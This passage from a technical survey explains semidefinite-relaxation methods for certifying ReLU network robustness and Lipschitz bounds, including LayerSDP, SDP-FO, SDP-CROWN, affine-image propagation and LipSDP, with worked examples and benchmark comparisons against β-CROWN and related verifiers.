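The cuts and branching helped most on the network with eight hidden layers, where they raised the share of images certified by 12 percentage points and the running time by 40%. β-CROWN still certified far more images on that network. On the other three networks, the semidefinite method certified more images than β-CROWN but took 6 to 270 times as long.

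Products seem to have helped more than eigenvector cuts and branching. They raised the certified share to 90% and 70% on the networks with five and eight hidden layers, compared with 80% and 47% for cuts and branching. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams used different computers and reported different perturbation sizes for the network with eight hidden layers. Both papers give the same LayerSDP percentages for the two networks, but this is only weak evidence that the test problems were the same, because the 2022 paper took its percentages from Batten and colleagues. No experiment has combined the two methods.

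### An exact convex formulation

One can also start from a program that has no gap and choose how to relax it. Brown and colleagues rewrite verification in terms of non-negative quantities: the post-activations z, the differences s = z − y, and the distances of the inputs from their limits. They then replace the condition Z ⪰ 0 with the stronger condition that Z is completely positive, meaning it is a sum of matrices vvᵀ in which every vector v has only non-negative entries.

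This condition makes the program exact. Each vector in the sum represents one assignment, up to scaling. Linear equalities that are also imposed in squared form hold in every assignment, so each assignment matches the network's weights and biases. All the values are non-negative, so each assignment satisfies the input limits. The products z_i s_i add up to zero over all assignments and none is negative, so every product is zero. Each assignment is therefore a real run of the network. The optimal Z is an average of real runs, so its output cannot exceed f*.

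The objective and all the other constraints are linear, so the program is convex. It is still NP-hard because of the complete positivity constraint, which is now the only source of difficulty in verification. Even checking whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

In the multiplier form, the remainder R now only has to be copositive instead of positive semidefinite. The complete description of ReLU layers also uses a copositivity condition.

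A tractable version, the doubly non-negative relaxation, requires Z to be positive semidefinite and all its entries to be non-negative. Its counterpart in the multiplier form is R = S + N, the standard substitute for copositivity. Each entry of the non-negative matrix N is the multiplier of one product, so the program includes all pairwise products. A network with 300 unstable neurons and five inputs has 610 non-negative quantities and therefore 185,745 products. Brown and colleagues prove that adding products of any linear inequalities already in the program cannot tighten it further.

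The relaxation can still have a gap. In the running example, the non-negative quantities are z_i, z_i − y_i, 1 − x_j and 1 + x_j. Including all of their products gives a bound of 2.162, the same as the two products in the opening table give. A hierarchy of stronger semidefinite conditions approaches complete positivity, but each level needs much larger matrices.

### What the ablation measures

Brown and colleagues tested how much each condition contributes. They generated 100 random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output, and found the true optimum with mixed-integer programming. The doubly non-negative relaxation was often exact. LayerSDP and DeepSDP were exact in some cases, and the 2018 program was never exact. All three had median gaps orders of magnitude larger than that of the doubly non-negative relaxation.

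They then removed one condition at a time. Without the requirement that the entries of Z be non-negative, the relative errors ranged from 243 to 51,000. These errors don't measure the value of linking neurons, because dropping non-negativity also removes the limit on the square of each input. In this formulation, that limit comes from the product of the input's distances to its lower and upper bounds. Without it, the inputs can have any variance. A ReLU's relaxed output grows with the variance of its input, so the program has no finite bound if even one output weight has the harmful sign. The finite errors probably reflect where the solver stopped. Earlier programs limit the squares of the inputs separately, and their errors were far smaller.

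Removing the squared versions of the network equations gave errors from 63 to 40,000. The squared equations make s equal z − y in every assignment. They matter only if s is a separate variable, because a program that writes z − y in place of s, as the 2018 program and DeepSDP do, satisfies them automatically.

### Low-rank solutions and the search for a certificate

Interior-point solvers cannot handle the doubly non-negative relaxation for networks of practical size. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) replaces Z with YYᵀ, where Y has two columns. If Z has 1,000 rows, this reduces the number of unknowns from about 500,000 to 2,000. YYᵀ is always positive semidefinite, so the solver only has to enforce the linear constraints and keep the entries non-negative.

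The new problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local maximum. The value there can be below the maximum of the relaxation, and even below f*, so it is not a certified bound. Certifying it requires multipliers that give the same value as an upper bound. These multipliers must have the right signs and be zero for every slack constraint, and the remainder R must be positive semidefinite and satisfy RY = 0.

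For the 2018 program, these conditions normally leave only one candidate set of multipliers, so one can compute it from linear equations and check the eigenvalues of R. This method fails for the doubly non-negative relaxation, because many products are zero at the same time and their multipliers can compensate for one another. The solver returns only one of many possible sets, so if its R has a negative eigenvalue, another set might still work.

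Zhang and colleagues therefore search the whole family for the multipliers that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of R. If the resulting eigenvalue is not negative, the solution is optimal and the bound is valid. If it is negative and the relaxation has a strictly feasible point, the solver has stopped at a local maximum. They allow small errors in the conditions because numerical solutions never satisfy them exactly.

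On 100 random networks like those of Brown and colleagues, the two-column version found the optimum of the relaxation in 95% of cases, and the search certified each of these optima. On wider and deeper networks with two inputs, it found the optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture. The search never certified a suboptimal solution. In 0.075% of cases, it ran out of time before confirming a bound that matched the true optimum.

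So far, the method can find candidate bounds with little computation but needs much more to prove them, because the search for a certificate is itself a semidefinite program with a matrix as large as the one the factorisation was meant to avoid. The published timings show the two-column version scaling much better than an interior-point solver, which ran out of memory on a network with eleven layers of eleven neurons. But these timings exclude the search for a certificate, and the test networks had all weights equal to 1 and a single permitted input.

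The search can stop early, since any multipliers that make R positive semidefinite are sufficient. If the smallest eigenvalue of R is slightly negative, the correction for rounding errors described earlier still turns the candidate into a valid, slightly larger bound. Zhang and colleagues leave a faster search to future work.

### Blocks and propagated ranges on aircraft networks

Khalife and colleagues use product constraints on a larger scale by applying them only within blocks of at most ten unstable neurons. Each block has up to 20 non-negative quantities (z and z − y for each neuron) and a 20-by-20 multiplier matrix of the form S + N. A block adds about 430 unknowns, so a network with 300 unstable neurons would need about 13,000. A block may contain neurons from different layers, or neurons from the same layer whose incoming weights point in similar directions.

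They combined the blocks with the layer-by-layer polytopes described earlier, which tighten the ranges of the hidden neurons. They bounded each layer's activations along each neuron's axis and along the 25 directions that the next weight matrix amplifies most.

The table compares results on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, using the inputs from the "clear of conflict" property. The widths are averages for the first output. The times for the semidefinite programs are per bound, and a network with five outputs needs ten bounds.

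| Method | Average width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program, neurons treated separately | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| With blocks | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
| With blocks and propagated polytopes | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, plus propagation |
| NNV | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| α-CROWN, single pass | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| CORA | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |

Even the basic semidefinite program gave intervals less than half as wide as α-CROWN's, and it took about 83 seconds per network. With the blocks added, it took 29 times as long. With propagated polytopes as well, the intervals were a quarter as wide as α-CROWN's, and the ten final bounds took about 43 minutes.

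That figure excludes the propagation. The average time per direction rose from 0.03 seconds in the first hidden layer to 14.2 seconds in the sixth. With two directions for each of about 50 neurons, the sixth layer alone would take more than 20 minutes if the programs ran one after another. The programs are independent, so Khalife and colleagues ran them in parallel. They left the blocks out of this stage because the small improvement in the ranges did not justify the extra time.

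The widths come from a single pass of each method. Given enough time, α,β-CROWN can make its intervals exact through branch and bound, and the study does not report how narrow they would be after 43 minutes. The semidefinite program therefore has a clear advantage only for a single pass, or for users who can spend much more time on each bound.

Khalife and colleagues also use branching themselves. They proved the "clear of conflict" property and two others for all the networks to which these apply. The other two require that the first output not be the smallest, so at least one of the remaining four must be no larger than it. This is a choice between four inequalities, y_j ≤ y₁ for j from 2 to 5, where y_j now stands for the j-th output. A single program can cover all four by giving each inequality a non-negative multiplier μ_j, not all of them zero, and proving that

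Σ μ_j(y_j − y₁) ≤ 0.

If all four differences were positive, this sum would be positive too, so at least one inequality must hold for each input. Different inputs may satisfy different inequalities. If no multipliers work for the whole input set, the verifier splits the set and tries again on each part. It needs to compute the computationally intensive ranges only once, before the first split, because they remain valid for every part.

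## Solving the program for larger networks

The semidefinite programs described so far took minutes or hours per image on networks with a few hundred neurons, mostly because they relied on interior-point solvers. These solvers need few steps, but each step solves a linear system with one unknown per multiplier. With m multipliers, the system has m² coefficients, and solving it takes time proportional to m³. For the earlier network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons, the program without repeated-activation constraints has 1,203 unknowns, and its coefficients fit into 12 megabytes. Adding constraints on all pairs of neurons increases this to 81,003 unknowns and about 52 gigabytes, and each step takes roughly 300,000 times as long.

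The semidefinite program has one unknown for every pair of activations, so with n activations, interior-point methods need memory that grows as n⁴ and running time that grows as n⁶. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) gives these rates and estimates that a network with 10,000 activations would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

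Using fewer multipliers helps only up to a point, because the solver also works with full n-by-n matrices. In the moment form, Z contains the product of every pair of activations, even from distant layers. If the input and nine hidden layers all have the same width, 72% of the entries of Z link layers that are not neighbours. The basic ReLU constraints never use these entries, but the condition Z ⪰ 0 does. In the multiplier form, the matching entries of R are zero, but the solver needs the inverse of R, which is usually full.

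### Splitting the matrix by layers

The zeros in R make it possible to replace one large matrix inequality with several small ones. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1) has a zero where the first variable would meet the third. Its quadratic form is

a² − 2ab + 2b² − 2bc + c² = (a − b)² + (b − c)².

The first square uses only a and b, and the second uses only b and c. Each has a two-by-two matrix, and each matrix contributes 1 to the shared middle entry, 2. In a larger program, the solver computes how to divide the shared entries.

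Such a split always exists if the pattern of non-zero entries is chordal. The pattern defines a graph with one vertex for each row and an edge for each non-zero entry off the diagonal. It is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge between two vertices that are not neighbors in the cycle. A matrix with a chordal pattern is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, one for each group of mutually connected vertices that cannot be enlarged.

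Without a chordal pattern, the split can fail. For example, a matrix for four variables in a ring, with 1.5 on the diagonal, 1 for three of the neighbouring pairs, −1 for the fourth and 0 elsewhere, is positive definite but can't be split into positive semidefinite blocks for the neighbouring pairs. Each two-by-two block would have 1 or −1 off the diagonal, so its diagonal entries would have to add up to at least 2. The four blocks would therefore need a total of at least 8, but the matrix's diagonal adds up to only 6.

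A feedforward network has a chordal pattern because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. Every block contains two neighbouring layers and, for output bounds, the constant 1. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) proves that the split does not loosen the bound in a related program, which limits how fast a network's output can change. The paper tests the split on random networks with up to 50 layers and 50 neurons per layer. For the largest network, the split replaces a matrix of 2,452 rows with 49 blocks of at most 100 rows each. The advantage over the unsplit program was greatest for networks with more than 20 layers.

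Multipliers that link distant neurons fill in the zeros. When Xue and colleagues number the neurons from first to last and link pairs up to t places apart, each block grows by t rows. Linking all pairs leaves a single full block. Even a repeated-activation constraint between neighbouring layers enlarges the blocks, because it multiplies a neuron in the later layer by the pre-activation of a neuron in the earlier one. That pre-activation is computed from the layer before that, so the constraint links three layers. Fazlyab and colleagues found that the pairs that tightened the bound were those across layers, so the most useful repeated-activation constraints also enlarge the blocks. Some product constraints, such as those that multiply two post-activations in neighbouring layers, still fit into an existing block.

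Boyer and colleagues timed LayerSDP, which uses this decomposition, against the undivided 2018 program on nine-layer networks for handwritten digits. The time per image fell from 6,717 to 559 seconds with 100 neurons per layer, and from 48,817 to 906 seconds with 200. LayerSDP also deletes inactive neurons, which accounts for part of the gain.

### One program for all classes

Boyer and colleagues' program, published in July 2026, covers all wrong classes at once by adding one variable per class. They shrink the program by removing neurons that are always active. Such a neuron's output equals its input (z = y), so the verifier can replace it with a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations.

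This substitution conflicts with the split into blocks. Suppose an active neuron in layer 2 feeds an unstable neuron in layer 3. The ReLU equality for the unstable neuron multiplies its output by its inputs. After the substitution, one of those inputs is a sum over layer 1, so the equality contains products of values from layers 1 and 3, which no block includes. Boyer and colleagues replace each such product with linear upper and lower limits based on the ranges of its two factors. This turns the equality into a set of inequalities, which can loosen the bound.

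The table shows how many correctly classified images each method certified and the average time per image for all classes together. The version with products is the 2022 method of Lan and colleagues, using 10% of the available products.

| Network | All-classes program | LayerSDP | LayerSDP with products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, nine layers of 100 | 25 of 96 (5,896 s) | 41 of 96 (559 s) | 41 of 96 (3,699 s) |
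| Digits, nine layers of 200 | 71 of 100 (5,054 s) | 56 of 100 (906 s) | 56 of 100 (12,184 s) |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 121 of 139 (2,091 s) | one image took 72,136 s | one image took 92,776 s |

With ten classes, the new program was slower than LayerSDP on both networks. It certified fewer images than LayerSDP on the narrower network and more on the wider one, where it used 60% of the products. Combining the classes made it computationally feasible to use that many products, so the higher count on the wider network does not come from the all-classes formulation alone.

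The new program is clearly faster when there are many classes. On the network with 100 classes, it was about 34 times as fast as LayerSDP, which was timed on only one image. In a separate test, the new program's running time stayed nearly constant as the number of classes rose from 5 to 67. But the test with 100 classes is weak evidence that the program is useful in practice, because the network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly and each pixel could change by at most 0.001.

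Removing active neurons also sped up the older programs. It cut the running time of LayerSDP with products by more than half, whatever the share of stable neurons. The bound worsened least when most neurons were stable.

### Minimising an eigenvalue

Dathathri and colleagues avoid the matrix inequality by allowing R to have a negative eigenvalue and adding a penalty to the bound, as in the earlier correction for rounding errors.

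Let −δ be the smallest eigenvalue of R, and rescale the n inputs and activations so that their known ranges lie between −1 and 1. The output is then at most

d + (n + 1) · max(0, δ).

This holds for any d and any multipliers with the correct signs. The sign conditions are the only constraints left, so an optimiser can take a step and then reset any multiplier with the wrong sign to zero. Every step gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop as soon as the bound is small enough to prove the property.

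The single neuron z = max(0, x) with x between −1 and 1 shows how the penalty works. The multipliers τ = ½ and λ = 1 certify the bound d = 1, which is the true maximum. If d is lowered to 0.9 with the same multipliers, the smallest eigenvalue of R is about −0.037. The corrected bound is 0.9 + 3 × 0.037, or about 1.01, which is slightly loose but valid.

To improve the multipliers, the method computes the eigenvector v for the smallest eigenvalue of R. Raising a multiplier by one subtracts its constraint's value at v from v·Rv. If v violates the constraint, that value is negative, so raising the multiplier increases the eigenvalue. The method therefore raises the multipliers of constraints that v violates and lowers the others.

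The Lanczos algorithm finds this eigenvector using only products Rv of R with vectors v. The remainder r is a sum of terms that each involve one layer of the network, so a program can evaluate r with a forward pass and compute Rv by backpropagation. This takes about twice as long as an ordinary forward and backward pass. The program never stores R, so memory use grows in proportion to n. The computation runs on a graphics processor with standard machine-learning software.

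Dathathri and colleagues called the method SDP-FO and applied it to convolutional networks with about 10,000 and 20,000 activations. Earlier semidefinite verifiers had handled about 1,000. For a digit-classification network trained on adversarial images, SDP-FO certified 87.8% of 500 images against pixel changes of up to 0.1. A linear program certified 0.4%, and an attack failed to change the classification of 95.2%. Each combination of image and wrong class took up to three hours on one graphics processor.

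The method also handles quadratic properties directly. Dathathri and colleagues tested this on the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images from a short code. They bounded the squared distance between the generated image and the original as the code varied within a range. SDP-FO verified the property for ranges about 50 times as wide as interval arithmetic could handle.

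On small networks, where an interior-point solver could also run, SDP-FO's bounds were only slightly worse than the solver's, so the relaxation was the main source of looseness. The gap between SDP-FO's bounds and the attack results was wider on the network with 20,000 activations, and it widened further in preliminary tests on larger networks.

Bound propagation has since outperformed SDP-FO on box-shaped perturbation sets. *Beta-CROWN*, the 2021 paper that introduced β-CROWN, estimated that SDP-FO would need 5,400 hours on a graphics processor for 200 images. It reports that β-CROWN certified a larger share of images on average on the same networks, in about a thousandth of the time. Zhou and colleagues later tested newer versions on these networks. The table compares results for photographs in ten classes, with pixel changes of up to 2/255. BICCOS adds cutting planes to β-CROWN, and Clip-and-Verify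 also shrinks the input box and the neurons' ranges during branching.

| Network | SDP-FO | Survived attack | β-CROWN | Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Mix | 39.6% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% | 53.0% |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 47.8% | 55.6% | 51.0% | 56.5% | 57.5% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 32.8% | 64.0% | 47.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 46.0% | 62.0% | 55.0% | 60.5% | 63.5% |

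The first attack column is for the images used to test SDP-FO, and the second is for those used to test the other two methods. The two columns differ by at most two percentage points, so the choice of images cannot explain Clip-and-Verify's lead of 8 to 19 points. Clip-and-Verify took 5 to 8 seconds on average on the images it certified.

### Low-rank factorisation

The low-rank factorisation that *(DNN)²* applies to the doubly non-negative relaxation also works for the 2018 program. It replaces Z with UUᵀ, where U has only a few columns. In 2020, Zhang used two columns to test when the relaxation is exact on a convolutional network. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022) developed the approach into a verifier with up to ten columns. For a digit classifier with 200 ReLUs, Z has nearly a million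 entries, while a ten-column U has fewer than 10,000.

With one column, the factorised problem is the exact verification problem, and adding columns can only raise the maximum. The local maximum that a solver finds is again not a certified bound. But the solver also returns multipliers, which are also multipliers of the semidefinite program because the dual is the same for every rank. Inserting them into R and correcting for any negative eigenvalue gives a valid bound. Because the dual is the same, this bound is never smaller than the optimum of the full semidefinite program, even though the low-rank problem may have a smaller maximum.

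The smallest eigenvalue of R also shows whether the solver has found the best solution. If it is zero, the bound from the multipliers equals the value of the local maximum, so both are optimal. If it is negative, the corresponding eigenvector gives a direction in which the objective can increase. Adding this vector to U as a new column lets the solver leave the local maximum.

The test requires the multipliers at a local maximum to be unique. Chiu and Zhang proved this for the 2018 constraints, provided the solver does not stop at the corner of a ReLU.

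Chiu and Zhang evaluated the low-rank method on adversarially trained networks with ball-shaped perturbation sets. In their main example, an attack failed on 77.4% of the images. The low-rank method certified 76.2%, compared with 20.9% for a verifier based on linear relaxation and 67.2% for α,β-CROWN before it timed out. The low-rank method's running time still grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, which rules out large convolutional networks.

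### One multiplier per layer inside bound propagation

Ordinary bound propagation is loose when the perturbation set is a ball, because it gives each neuron a separate range. In *SDP-CROWN* (2025), Chiu and colleagues accounted for the dependence between neurons with one multiplier per layer.

Suppose a layer's pre-activations y lie in a ball of radius ρ around a centre ŷ. Bound propagation needs a linear function with c·z ≤ g·y + h for every y in the ball. For given slopes g, the task is to find a small constant h. Take any λ > 0 and add the non-negative term ½λ(ρ² − |y − ŷ|²):

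c·z − g·y ≤ ½λρ² + Σ [c_i z_i − g_i y_i − ½λ(y_i − ŷ_i)²].

Each bracket now contains only one neuron, so one can maximise it separately. For an active neuron, z_i = y_i, and the bracket equals

(c_i − g_i + λŷ_i)y_i − ½λy_i² − ½λŷ_i².

The maximum of at − ½λt² over t ≥ 0 is a²/(2λ) if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The same step with t = −y_i covers an inactive neuron. Combining the two cases gives

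h = ½λ(ρ² − |ŷ|²) + Σ φ_i²/(2λ), where φ_i = max(0, c_i − g_i + λŷ_i, g_i − λŷ_i).

Chiu and colleagues derive the same formula by taking the dual of a small semidefinite program. Every positive λ gives a valid h, so the verifier can improve λ and the slopes together by gradient steps. A full semidefinite program would need about n² unknowns for the same layer.

In the running example with the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 as its input set, the pre-activations fill a disc of radius √2 around zero. With slopes of ½, the best constant is h = 1, so the output is at most (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1. Since x₁ is at most 1, this gives an upper bound of 2, which is the true maximum. Ordinary bound propagation gives each pre-activation the range −√2 to √2. The output is then bounded by x₁ + √2, which gives an upper bound of about 2.414.

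For deeper layers, the verifier needs a new ball around each layer's values. Multiplying the previous layer's radius by ‖W‖, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector, gives a valid radius. The ReLU never increases distances, so this radius remains valid after it is applied.

Chiu and colleagues compared SDP-CROWN with other verifiers on 200 images per network. On the largest network, which had about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of the images, taking 73 seconds per image. α-CROWN certified 2.5% and BICCOS certified 6%. An attack failed on 72.5% of the images. However, they had trained all the networks to keep the stretching factors small, and multiplying these factors together already gives a crude limit on how much the output can change. This limit alone certified 47.5% of the images, and computing it once for the whole network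 took 1.2 seconds.

A comparison with a full semidefinite program was possible only on the smallest network, which has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Chiu and colleagues solved the full program by low-rank factorisation and certified 53% of the images, at 0.3 hours each. SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% at 2.5 seconds each, and BICCOS 38% at 198 seconds. With one multiplier per layer, SDP-CROWN therefore certified fewer images than the full program but took about 1/400 of the time.

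### Affine-image propagation

Enclosing each layer's values in a ball can lose a lot of information. For example, if a layer has pre-activations y₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂, and its inputs lie in the unit disc, then y₁ − y₂ = 0.2x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The smallest disc around zero that contains all the pre-activations has radius √2 and allows differences of up to 2. An ellipse with horizontal and vertical axes does no better, because the true region is a narrow ellipse along the diagonal.

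In November 2026, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, kept the actual shape by stating the limit for x instead of y. In the simplest case, x lies in a ball of radius ρ around x̂. Each neuron now gets its own multiplier λ_i. The derivation again subtracts ½λ_i(y_i − ŷ_i)² for each neuron, but it has to add the same terms back. With y = Wx + b, their sum is half of

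(x − x̂)·M(x − x̂), where M = Wᵀ diag(λ) W.

This is at most σρ² if σ is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of M. The constant becomes

h = ½σρ² + Σ [φ_i²/(2λ_i) − ½λ_i ŷ_i²],

where φ_i uses λ_i in place of λ. If all the λ_i are equal, σ is λ‖W‖² and the formula reduces to SDP-CROWN with the enlarged ball.

The exact condition σI ⪰ M is a dense matrix inequality, which would bring back the original difficulty. Chiu and colleagues replace it with a condition on the rows of M, using the fact that the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix never exceeds its largest row sum of absolute values. For the matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), this bound is 5, while the largest eigenvalue is about 4.30. Rescaling the variables changes the row sums but not the eigenvalues, and the best scaling makes both row sums about 4.30. When M has negative entries, the bound can stay loose even after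 the best scaling. The method optimises the scaling together with the multipliers. In convolutional layers, most entries of M away from the diagonal are zero, so the row sums are quick to compute.

The method also optimises the slopes g freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN. The next table shows the share of images each method certified and the average time per image, with balls as perturbation sets. Training kept the stretching factors small in the first three networks but not in the last two. The two CNN-A networks have the same architecture.

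| Network | Survived attack | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two layers of 100 | 50.5% | 40.5% (58 s) | 32.5% (1.9 s) | 44% (2.1 s) | 49.5% (8.4 s) |
| Photographs, CNN-A | 55.5% | 20% (98 s) | 49% (4.8 s) | 51.5% (2.9 s) | 54% (8.7 s) |
| Photographs, ConvLarge | 72.5% | 6% (140 s) | 63.5% (39 s) | 66.5% (7.7 s) | 70.5% (14 s) |
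| Digits, ordinary training | 98% | 30.5% (112 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Adv | 63.5% | 13.5% (123 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) |

SDP-CROWN certified 49% of the images on CNN-A but only 9% on CNN-A-Adv, where it certified fewer than BICCOS. The perturbation sets also differ in size, but the stretching factors differ far more, with a product of about 1 for CNN-A and 632 for CNN-A-Adv. On the first three networks, the 2026 method used the same propagated balls as SDP-CROWN, so its gains there do not come from the affine image. On the last two, it added the affine image for the first layer only.

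For balls, methods that keep some of the semidefinite program's links between neurons certify far more than branch and bound with linear relaxations. The ranking is reversed for boxes, where branch and bound certifies more than the semidefinite methods. The affine-image method also applies to boxes in principle, but Chiu and colleagues tested it only on balls. The networks without special training were fairly small. CNN-A-Adv has about 6,200 ReLUs, roughly a tenth as many as ConvLarge.

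### From a numerical solution to a proof

Solvers work with rounded numbers, so their output is not yet a proof. The earlier proof for the running example had coefficients rounded to three decimals and a bound of 2.414. The rounded version cannot be an exact identity, because 2.414 is slightly less than 1 + √2 = 2.41421…, the smallest provable bound.

For a small program, one can round the multipliers to simple fractions and then recompute d. Rounding them to 17/20, 7/20 and 7/10 gives

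169/70 − (z₁ + z₂) = (17/20)(1 − x₁²) + (7/20)(1 − x₂²)
+ (7/10)[z₁(y₁ − z₁) + z₂(y₂ − z₂)]
+ (7/34)(z₁ + z₂ − 17/7)² + (17/20)(x₁ − (7/17)(z₁ + z₂))² + (7/20)(x₂ − z₁ + z₂)².

This identity is exact, and anyone can check it by expanding the right-hand side. The bound is 169/70, or about 2.41429, so making the proof exact raises the bound by less than 0.0001.

The eigenvalue correction also works for large networks, but the penalty (n + 1)δ grows with the network. With 20,000 activations and an eigenvalue of −10⁻⁶, the penalty is about 0.02, which can matter when the margin is small. The correction also requires a reliable lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue. The Lanczos algorithm approaches this eigenvalue from above, so stopping it early makes δ too small and can produce a false bound. Dathathri and colleagues therefore used Lanczos only to improve the multipliers. For the final bound,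 they computed a full eigendecomposition, which took five minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos step.

A full eigendecomposition is still subject to rounding error. To account for this error, one can find an approximate factor L such that LLᵀ is close to R + δI, then use interval arithmetic to bound every entry of the difference E = R + δI − LLᵀ. Since LLᵀ is positive semidefinite, the smallest eigenvalue of R is at least −δ minus the largest row sum of absolute values in E. This argument doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers or whether it converged, so it also works for deep networks that lack a strictly feasible Z.

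SDP-CROWN needs less checking because its formula holds for every positive λ. But the value used for the stretching factor ‖W‖ must not be too small, and the usual iterative methods can underestimate it because they approach it from below. The row sums in the affine-image method are upper limits, apart from rounding in the sums. All these methods also rely on the ranges of the hidden neurons, so an error there can invalidate the final bound even if R passes every test. The proof applies to the network in exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds at every layer. A user who needs a guarantee for the deployed version has to bound that rounding error and subtract it from the margin.

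Such checks could help explain one discrepancy in the published results. In the 2025 comparison, the full semidefinite program certified 53% of the images on the digit network with two layers of 100 neurons. The 2026 paper describes the same network and perturbation size, but its attack failed on only 50.5% of the images. The two figures cannot both be right for the same images, because no attack can succeed on a correctly certified image. The images or the network may have differed, or one of the computations may contain an error. With the multipliers for each certified image, an independent program could recheck the bounds without solving the semidefinite program again.

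## Lipschitz bounds and training with the same multipliers

Each certified bound so far applies to a single perturbation set, so a verifier has to solve at least one new program for every image. A Lipschitz bound covers all inputs at once. It is a number L with

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The smallest such L is the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. The method of multipliers can bound it if the variables describe the difference between two runs of the network instead of a single run.

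### From one input to two

Run the network on x and x′, and write Δx, Δy and Δz for the differences in the inputs, pre-activations and post-activations. For one hidden layer with weight matrix W, the biases cancel and Δy = WΔx. Applying the slope bound to the same neuron at both inputs gives the incremental constraint

Δz_i(Δy_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0

for any activation function with slopes between 0 and 1. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, combined these constraints into a semidefinite program called LipSDP. If the output layer has weight matrix V, the program looks for non-negative multipliers λ_i and the smallest ρ such that the remainder r in

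ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖VΔz‖² = 2 Σ λ_i Δz_i(Δy_i − Δz_i) + r

is never negative. The left side is then non-negative for every pair of inputs, so √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. With Λ = diag(λ), the matrix of r has the rows

(ρI, −WᵀΛ) and (−ΛW, 2Λ − VᵀV).

The constant 1 is missing from the vector because no constraint has a linear term. The program contains no perturbation set and no biases.

For the running example, the proof is

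4‖Δx‖² − (Δz₁ + Δz₂)² = 4[Δz₁(Δy₁ − Δz₁) + Δz₂(Δy₂ − Δz₂)]
+ 2(Δy₁ − Δz₁)² + 2(Δy₂ − Δz₂)² + (Δz₁ − Δz₂)².

The Lipschitz bound is therefore 2, which is exact because the output equals 2x₁ wherever both neurons are active. For deeper networks, LipSDP stacks the differences from all layers into one vector, as DeepSDP does with the values themselves.

### Variants with fewer multipliers

Multiplying the stretching factors ‖W‖ of all layers also gives a Lipschitz bound, and it needs no solver. It can be very loose, because the direction that one layer stretches most may hardly matter to the next. Take the network

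max(0, 10x₁) + 10 max(0, x₂).

The first layer stretches x₁ by 10 and the second multiplies the other neuron by 10, so no path through the network has a gain of more than 10, but the product of the layers' stretching factors is about 100.

| Method | Multipliers | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|
| Product of stretching factors | none | 100.5 |
| LipSDP-Layer | one per layer | 55.5 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | one per neuron | 14.1 |
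| True Lipschitz constant | | 14.1 |

In tests by Fazlyab and colleagues, bounding a network with a single hidden layer of 3,000 neurons took 735 seconds with one multiplier per neuron and 473 seconds with one per layer. For a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons, they split the layers into groups of five, bounded each group separately and multiplied the results. This took 708 seconds with one multiplier per neuron and 216 seconds with one per layer, but multiplying the group bounds brings back some of the looseness of multiplying a separate bound for every layer.

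On networks with five hidden layers trained to recognise digits, LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds than two earlier methods. The bounds were close to the stretching factor of the product of all the weight matrices. This number isn't always a lower limit on the true constant, though Fazlyab and colleagues treat it as one and conclude that their bounds are nearly exact. The network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) returns x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, yet the product of its weight matrices is 2. LipSDP also gives 2, and it cannot give less because it ignores the biases. With biases of 1, both neurons would be active near zero and the slope there would be 2. The comparison therefore shows only that LipSDP's bounds are close to the best possible without using the biases.

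### Certified radii

Suppose a classifier's score for the right class exceeds every other score by at least m. The vector c that picks out a margin has length √2, so a Lipschitz bound L limits the change in any margin to √2 L‖Δx‖. The label cannot change as long as

‖Δx‖ < m / (√2 L).

With m = 3 and L = 10, the certified radius is about 0.21. After one run of LipSDP, a user can compute the radius for any number of images by division. Replacing V with the difference of two of its rows bounds a score difference directly. This can give a larger radius but requires solving one program per pair of classes.

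The radius limits the Euclidean length of the change to the whole input. If each of n_x pixels may change by up to ε, that length can reach ε√n_x, which is 28ε for a digit image with 784 pixels. The certified ε is then 1/28 of the radius.

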